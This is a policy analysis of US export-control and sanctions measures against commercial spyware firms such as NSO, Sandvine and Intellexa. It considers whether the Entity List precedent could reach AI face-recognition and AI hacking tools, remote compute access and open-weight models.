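The Commerce and State Departments said they would monitor whether Sandvine kept its commitments. But the rule that removed the company from the list, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities, Revision of an Entry, and Removal of Entries* (2024), contains no conditions. It took effect on 23 October and states only that the End-User Review Committee had reviewed information received through the normal removal procedure. If Sandvine returned to its old customers, the committee would have to vote to list it again.

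A senior Commerce official, Matthew Borman, called the case a clear example of how the list can "shape corporate behavior in favor of human rights". It is the best example so far, because leaving dozens of countries is expensive and the company did so within months. But much of the evidence consisted of promises and unfinished withdrawals. *Proceed with caution* (2024), by the digital rights group Access Now, welcomed the reforms but warned against setting a precedent for removing companies too early.

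NSO has spent years asking to be removed from the list, as Sandvine was, without success. Sandvine was probably easier to persuade to change because internet providers in democracies also bought its network equipment, so it had a respectable business to fall back on. A company whose only business is selling spyware to governments has much less to gain from giving up its worst customers.

### The request to list three Indian companies

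On 9 September 2026 three members of Congress asked the commerce secretary to list several Indian companies accused of hacking for hire: BellTroX, CyberRoot, and Sunkissed Organic Farms (formerly Appin Technology) and its subsidiaries. Hack-for-hire firms break into accounts for private clients, whereas NSO sells software to governments.

In the letter, published by Wyden's office (2026), Senators Ron Wyden and Sheldon Whitehouse and Representative Pat Harrigan accused the hackers of stealing data from thousands of Americans. They said the targets included more than 1,000 lawyers at major American firms. They also objected to lawsuits in foreign courts that had suppressed American reporting, including one in India that led to an order forcing the worldwide removal of a Reuters investigation.

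The members of Congress did not cite the NSO listing or the 2023 amendment. They argued almost entirely from harm to Americans, which is a sensible way to approach an administration less interested in human rights abroad. BIS could have accepted that argument before 2023. The members also expected a listing to cut the companies off from American cloud infrastructure, although renting computing capacity probably needs no licence.

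Reuters reported in *US lawmakers call on American government to blacklist three Indian hack-for-hire firms* (2026) that executives at all three companies have denied wrongdoing and that the Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment. Reuters is in litigation with a group that says it represents Appin's alumni.

### Restrictions on use, travel and money

The Biden administration also used powers outside export control to deal with American agencies as customers, and with the people who run spyware companies.

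President Biden restricted federal use of spyware on 27 March 2023, the day before the BIS amendment took effect. The White House's *Executive Order 14093* (2023) sets out two tests, and an agency may not use a product that fails either. The first covers counter-intelligence, and a product can fail it if, for example, a foreign government has used it to break into US government computers, or if a foreign government that spies on the United States controls the product's maker.

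The second test is mainly about human rights. A product can fail if a foreign government has used it, or another of the seller's products, to intimidate activists or journalists or suppress dissent. It can also fail if the seller supplies governments that engage in systematic political repression. The order therefore expressly makes abuse of a government's critics a sufficient reason on its own, which BIS avoided doing in 2021.

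The order falls short of a complete ban. Each agency decides whether a product poses a significant risk, and may consider whether the seller has cancelled the contracts that caused the problem. Testing and research are exempt, and certain senior officials can waive the prohibition for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances. Agencies must consider export control information, but being on the Entity List does not automatically disqualify a seller.

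In February 2024 the State Department announced a policy of refusing visas to people involved in the misuse of commercial spyware. The following month the Treasury sanctioned two people and five companies connected with Intellexa. Bloomberg Government's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (2025) calls these the first US sanctions over the alleged misuse of phone spyware.

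The Treasury again combined the two motives. Its *Treasury Sanctions Members of the Intellexa Commercial Spyware Consortium* (2024) first describes the targeting of Americans, including officials and journalists, then human rights abuses. According to Willkie's *OFAC targets commercial surveillance tools* (2024), the legal basis was an executive order on malicious cyber activity rather than the Treasury's separate human rights programme.

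In September 2024 the Treasury sanctioned five more people and another company. A senior official quoted by CyberScoop said the aim was accountability regardless of the "shell games" that spyware companies play with their corporate structures. Sanctions on individuals serve that aim better than the Entity List, because a person cannot escape them by registering a new company.

Officials said in September 2024 that Intellexa had kept selling spyware after the first sanctions, according to The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*. Researchers at Recorded Future found that use of Predator, Intellexa's spyware, appeared to slow in 2025 but continued in several countries, including Iraq and probably Pakistan. They cautioned that Intellexa had changed how it named its web domains, which made it harder to track and may explain some of the apparent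 decline.

### The reversals since 2025

On 30 December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three of the seven people it had named: Merom Harpaz, Andrea Gambazzi and Sara Hamou. It told Reuters that this was part of the "normal administrative process" (The Hacker News, 2025), but gave no reason in its announcement.

The timing was odd because Google had warned earlier that month that Intellexa had evaded restrictions and was still selling spyware, and Senate committee staff from both parties had asked for a briefing. Five senators complained in a letter published by Senator Bennet's office (2026) that the Treasury had lifted the sanctions on the three people without providing one. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted one of the three in connection with Predator abuses. The other sanctions on the group remained in place, as did the Entity List entries, which the Treasury cannot remove.

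The government has also moved closer to using spyware itself. Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware*, an NPR report from May 2026, traces a $2 million contract that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed in 2024 with Paragon, which makes the spyware Graphite. The Biden administration soon paused the contract to check whether it complied with the executive order. The Trump administration revived it in August 2025, and ICE closed it out on 20 January 2026.

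On 1 April 2026 ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, acknowledged in a letter to members of Congress that he had approved the use of spyware by the agency's investigators. He did not name the product. The Department of Homeland Security says it has not "entered another contract with Paragon Solutions, Inc.", but Paragon has since merged with REDLattice, so ICE could still be getting Paragon's spyware through another company.

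Lyons said that ICE complies with the executive order, which may be true but is hard to check. WhatsApp found that attackers had targeted more than 90 of its users with Paragon's spyware, and researchers confirmed infections of journalists and activists in Italy, the kinds of targets that the order's second test describes. The order allows ICE to conclude that Paragon has dealt with the problem, and ICE might have done so, but it has not published its reasoning.

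None of this has altered section 744.11, and BIS could still list another spyware company on human rights grounds. But the government is becoming less willing to use its powers. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told NPR that "we're starting to see erosion" in the American position.

### The wider spyware market

The American measures may have deterred the industry as a whole, leaving fewer sellers, buyers or investors than there would otherwise have been, or they may only have moved business from the restricted companies to others. The available figures show that the market is still large, but they are not enough to establish whether either happened.

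The most detailed map of the spyware industry is *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them*, a 2024 report by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. It uses corporate registries and other public records to trace 435 entities in 42 countries between 1992 and 2023. Only 49 of these were spyware vendors. The rest were subsidiaries, suppliers, partners, holding companies, investors and individuals. A 2025 update covers 561 entities in 46 countries, but the list grew partly because of further research, so the increase does not measure growth in the market.

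The update identified 20 additional American investors, bringing the total to 31, more than in any other country. This suggests that the listings had not deterred American investors from the industry. It is not evidence of lawbreaking, because the Entity List does not prohibit investment.

Spyware also seems to have many buyers. In April 2026, according to Michigan Public, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that about 100 countries had access to spyware and other intrusion tools that could attack British devices. In 2023 the same agency said that more than 80 countries had bought commercial intrusion software over the previous decade. The figures measure somewhat different things, and neither shows how often governments use the tools or who supplied them.

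These figures count against strong deterrence, since there are still many sellers, investors and buyers. They don't rule out a weaker effect, because the market might have grown faster without the restrictions. There is some evidence of displacement in individual cases, such as the transfer of Candiru's staff to a new company. To show displacement across the market, researchers would need to know which customers left NSO, Candiru or Intellexa and what they bought instead, but governments rarely disclose that.

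## Applying the precedent to AI surveillance and AI hacking tools

The United States put AI companies on the Entity List for human rights reasons two years before it listed NSO. On 9 October 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 28 Chinese entities. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, and eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, and SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, which make face recognition and other AI software.

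### The Xinjiang listings

BIS wrote in the rule that all 28 Chinese entities had been "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in China's campaign of mass detention and high-technology surveillance against Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It relied only on foreign policy interests, not national security. This listing is a better precedent for AI surveillance than the NSO listing because BIS identified the customer, the place and the people who suffered. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the aim was to ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations", according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*.

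The restrictions were almost the same as those BIS later imposed on NSO, except that BIS would consider a few products, such as those that protect against chemical and biological agents, case by case.

Hikvision, which had more than 34,000 employees, coped well with the listing. Its accounts show that revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 81 billion in 2021, and sales outside China remained a little over a quarter of revenue. Its inventories roughly doubled during 2019, to about 11 billion yuan, which suggests it was stockpiling parts. Congress had separately barred federal agencies from buying Hikvision's cameras, so the listing was not the only American pressure on the company.

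SenseTime's revenue rose from about 3 billion yuan in 2019 to 4.7 billion in 2021, then fell to about 3.4 billion in 2023. Weaker spending by Chinese cities is a more likely cause of that fall than the listing, which was several years old by then, although later American limits on advanced chips probably made it worse. SenseTime did lose some goodwill abroad because of the listing. Within days, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was reviewing a joint project with the company, according to the trade journal WorldECR (2019), citing Bloomberg.

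The listing may have slowed these companies' growth, but the Chinese state, a large customer at home, was indifferent to US disapproval of them. NSO had to find customers abroad, many of them governments friendly to the United States.

### Face recognition

No prominent proposal for human rights controls on AI seems to be modeled on the NSO listing. The closest is an initiative that the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway announced in December 2021, a month after the listing. It led in March 2023 to a voluntary code under which governments promise to consider human rights when they license exports of surveillance technology. The code isn't specific to AI and concerns licensing rather than blacklisting. The case for extending the NSO precedent to AI therefore rests mostly on inference from how the 2021 listing worked, and it is stronger for some products than for others.

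BIS can often find a foreign face-recognition company to add to the Entity List, as it did in 2019. It can't list an American company that sells the same software to a foreign police force, because the list covers only foreign parties. It could list the police force instead. The American company would then need a licence to ship the police force anything, though perhaps not to let it use software on a server in the United States.

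Evidence of abuse is harder to get for AI surveillance than it was for Pegasus. Spyware leaves traces on a phone that researchers can examine, but a camera leaves no trace on the person it identifies. A protester arrested after a march may never learn whether software, an informer or a police officer identified her. Investigators have to rely on tenders, contracts, product manuals and leaked databases, which can show that a company sold a system to an abusive police force but rarely that the system led to a particular arrest.

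The lack of identified victims is a smaller legal problem than it looks, because BIS named no individual victim in 2019 or 2021 and the test requires only reasonable cause based on particular facts. It matters more politically, because the hacking of a journalist's phone is much easier to explain to the public than a procurement notice.

Face recognition companies depend on American technology, especially the chips they use to train their software. But once they have trained it, they can run it on modest hardware and keep selling it for years. A listing is therefore more likely to slow the next version than to disable systems already in use.

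It is also harder to hold these sellers responsible for what their customers do. NSO sold to a limited number of governments and could cut them off, whereas Hikvision sells cameras through distributors to shops and car parks as well as to police. It is reasonable to hold such a company responsible when it designed or installed a system for the police, but much less so when a distributor sold them a standard camera. In 2019, BIS wrote that the eight companies were "enabling" activities contrary to American interests, but it did not explain this distinction or say what each company had supplied.

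### AI hacking tools

A foreign company that sells governments an AI system for breaking into phones is much more like NSO. It is an identifiable seller with few customers, and its product has little use for ordinary businesses. BIS could reuse its 2021 reasoning almost unchanged, since it accused NSO only of developing and supplying the spyware. It would not have to decide who operates the tool, which could become even harder to determine if software chooses many of the steps itself.

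AI could weaken or strengthen the evidence linking an attack to the company that sold the hacking tool. Citizen Lab tied the 2024 and 2025 infections at Al Jazeera to Candiru partly because the code used techniques that Citizen Lab had seen in Candiru's spyware in 2021. An AI system that writes new code for each target might leave fewer such similarities. But if the seller uses an American company's model over the internet, that company may have records of the seller's requests, which no outsider would have if the seller ran the model on its own machines.

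Sellers also differ in how much they depend on American technology. NSO needed phones, servers and engineers, and could get most of them outside the United States. A company is far more exposed if its product stops working when an American AI provider closes its account. But the provider may be free to keep serving a listed company, because online access may not count as an export.

### Remote access and open models

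BIS has held since January 2009 that renting out computing power is not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS has treated software that stays on an American server in much the same way. It developed this policy when cloud customers mostly wanted storage and processing power. The policy suits AI poorly because a customer can get nearly all the value of a model without possessing it.

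On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule that narrows the gap for computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. It took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already provide these companies with significant computing power have 90 days to get a licence.

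The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. This equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips across all the data centres an operator has linked together, which is a lot of computing power for a spyware company but very little for a leading AI laboratory.

The rule would not have affected NSO, because it depends on where the customer has its headquarters, and Israel is not under an American arms embargo. It also controls the supply of chips to data centres, so it does not turn every use of an American model into an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives national security as the purpose and does not mention human rights. It states that the Treasury and the National Security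 Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which suggests that BIS no longer fully controls its own policy.

BIS could also use conditions on chip export licences to reach listed companies that rent computing power. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chip exports to China. As a condition, the Federal Register text requires the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers and prevent remote access by prohibited parties under part 744, which contains the Entity List. If BIS attached the same condition to other chip licences, a company listed for human rights abuses would have trouble renting the chips as well as buying them. The condition would still not cover data centres that needed no licence.

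Open-weight models are a bigger problem. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Software and technology that a developer has published for anyone to download are generally not subject to the EAR, so a company on the Entity List can probably download an open-weight model lawfully.

When BIS tried to control model weights in January 2025, its rule covered only closed weights, not published models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights. The US now has no specific export control on the weights of even the most capable models.

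### Controlling the buyer, the product or the use

The Entity List is an end-user control, and its great advantage is that it burdens only the people who deal with a listed company. A security researcher in Ohio can ignore the NSO listing unless she works with NSO. But a listed company can change its name. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, give the example of Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. Tenco changed its name, and BIS had to amend the entry in 2022 and again in 2024. BIS did catch up with Tenco, but it took years, and an AI company can move its staff and software to a new firm in weeks.

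Item controls avoid this problem because they apply to the product, whoever buys it. BIS's October 2021 rule on intrusion software requires a licence for many exports of systems designed to deliver or control software that secretly breaks into computers. Security researchers had objected strongly to a broader version that BIS proposed in 2015. They often send each other code that exploits a flaw in order to get the flaw fixed, and they feared that licensing would delay them but not criminals.

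BIS largely accepted the objection. The 2021 rule leaves out technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, and a licence exception allows most other exports for defensive work. The exception excludes many sales to governments in countries of concern, as well as sales where the exporter knows or has reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without permission.

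The "specially designed" test works fairly well for a product built to break into phones, but much less well for a general AI model that can find flaws in software, write a tax program and plan a holiday. Such a model is not specially designed for intrusion, so the rule probably doesn't cover it. If BIS broadened the definition to include it, the researchers' objection would apply more strongly, because defenders would need licences to share the tools they use every day.

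In July 2024, BIS proposed an item control on face recognition systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, but not on the kind that unlocks a phone. The proposal would also have restricted exports to police and other security agencies in certain countries. BIS had not adopted it when President Biden left office in January 2025, and there is no sign that the Trump administration has revived it.

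A control of this kind would at least stop American companies from taking part in foreign police surveillance, and Ross defended the 2019 listings on much the same ground. That makes the main objection, that foreign police could buy from Hikvision instead, weaker than it sounds. They probably would, though, so the control would do little to reduce the number of cameras worldwide.

The European Union has gone furthest with end-use controls. Article 5 of its Regulation 2021/821 applies to "cyber-surveillance items" that are not on the EU's ordinary control list. An exporter needs permission if the authorities inform it that the items may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns through its own checks that the items are intended for such a use must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require permission. European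 officials can therefore stop a sale before any abuse occurs, without blacklisting the seller.

Exporters have an incentive not to investigate possible misuse, because their duty to report depends on what they know. The regulation partly addresses this by letting the authorities act on their own information and letting member states extend the duty to exporters who only suspect misuse. The regulation's definition is also hard to apply to face recognition, because it covers products specially designed for covert surveillance and a camera on a pole is in plain view. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidance, software for analysing stored video could qualify, but exporters still have to judge each product.

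The best way to control AI hacking tools is probably to restrict exports of products built for intrusion and to put sellers outside American or European jurisdiction on the Entity List. Face recognition has too many ordinary uses for a broad export control on the technology itself, so the customer and the intended use matter more.

### DeepSeek and the trade truce

All of these controls depend on a government willing to use them, and recently the American government has not been. In 2025 the End-User Review Committee approved the listing of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and other firms, but the Commerce Department did not publish the decisions. Reuters revealed this in June 2026 in a report carried by Malay Mail, *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). More than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks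 were also waiting. Commerce can hold up an approved listing because the committee's vote has no effect on exporters until the department publishes it.

A senior State Department official had told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations and tried to obtain advanced American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Other companies awaiting listing had reportedly supplied Russian drones that turned up in Poland. None of these grounds concerned human rights. If the administration was reluctant to act on them, it is unlikely to have been more willing to act over surveillance of dissidents.

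Sources told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of worsening relations with Beijing. Koren and Spicher calculate that BIS added entities every 35 days on average between 2018 and 2024. Between October 2025 and 26 June 2026, it added none from any country. There is no sign that it has added any since then, or that the DeepSeek listing has taken effect.

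China has treated the list as negotiable. Foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to the state-run Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). In November 2026, the two governments extended their concessions at nearly the same time. BIS extended its suspension of the 50% ownership rule by two months, and China did the same with its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

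The Entity List still matters to companies already on it. Six of the seven US export enforcement actions in the first half of 2026 involved violations of it. But US officials would now have to weigh a human rights listing of a Chinese AI company against rare earths, tariffs and the next summit. A spyware company in a small friendly country has less leverage, although NSO's case shows that its government may lobby hard for it.

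### A hypothetical AI spyware company

Suppose a company in Lisbon sells a foreign interior ministry an AI agent that breaks into phones. An official enters a name, and the agent looks for a way into that person's phone and copies the messages. The ministry uses it against three dissidents living in Canada. A laboratory finds traces of the same tool on all three phones, and a leaked contract identifies the seller.

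The committee would have a strong case for listing the company. The laboratory's findings and the contract are specific facts that together give reasonable cause to believe the company supplied a tool for transnational repression. Since March 2023 the regulations have expressly included human rights among American foreign policy interests. The committee could list the company even though the company, the ministry and the victims were all outside the United States, and even though the company blamed its customer. Because the test also covers a "significant risk" of involvement, a contract with a ministry known for hacking its critics could be enough, even before there were any victims.

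Now suppose the company built the agent on an American model that it reaches online. After the listing, it would need a licence to import American servers or software. It would probably not need one to keep sending requests to the model, because it does not download the model and Portugal is not one of the countries covered by the November 2026 rule. But the code that the model writes and sends to Lisbon might count as exported software, and BIS's old guidance on cloud computing does not settle whether it does.

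The American provider would almost certainly close the account even though the law did not require it to, because it would not want to explain to Congress why it was still serving a blacklisted spyware maker. The company in Lisbon could try to return under another name or through a reseller, but it would have to keep deceiving its most important supplier. The listing could therefore seriously damage the company.

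If the company had built the agent on an open-weight model instead, the committee could list it on the same evidence, and the company would have the same trouble buying American servers. But it would already have the model on its own machines, and could download newer ones as developers published them. In that case, the Portuguese authorities could do more than BIS, because they could refuse permission to export the finished agent, whichever model it used.
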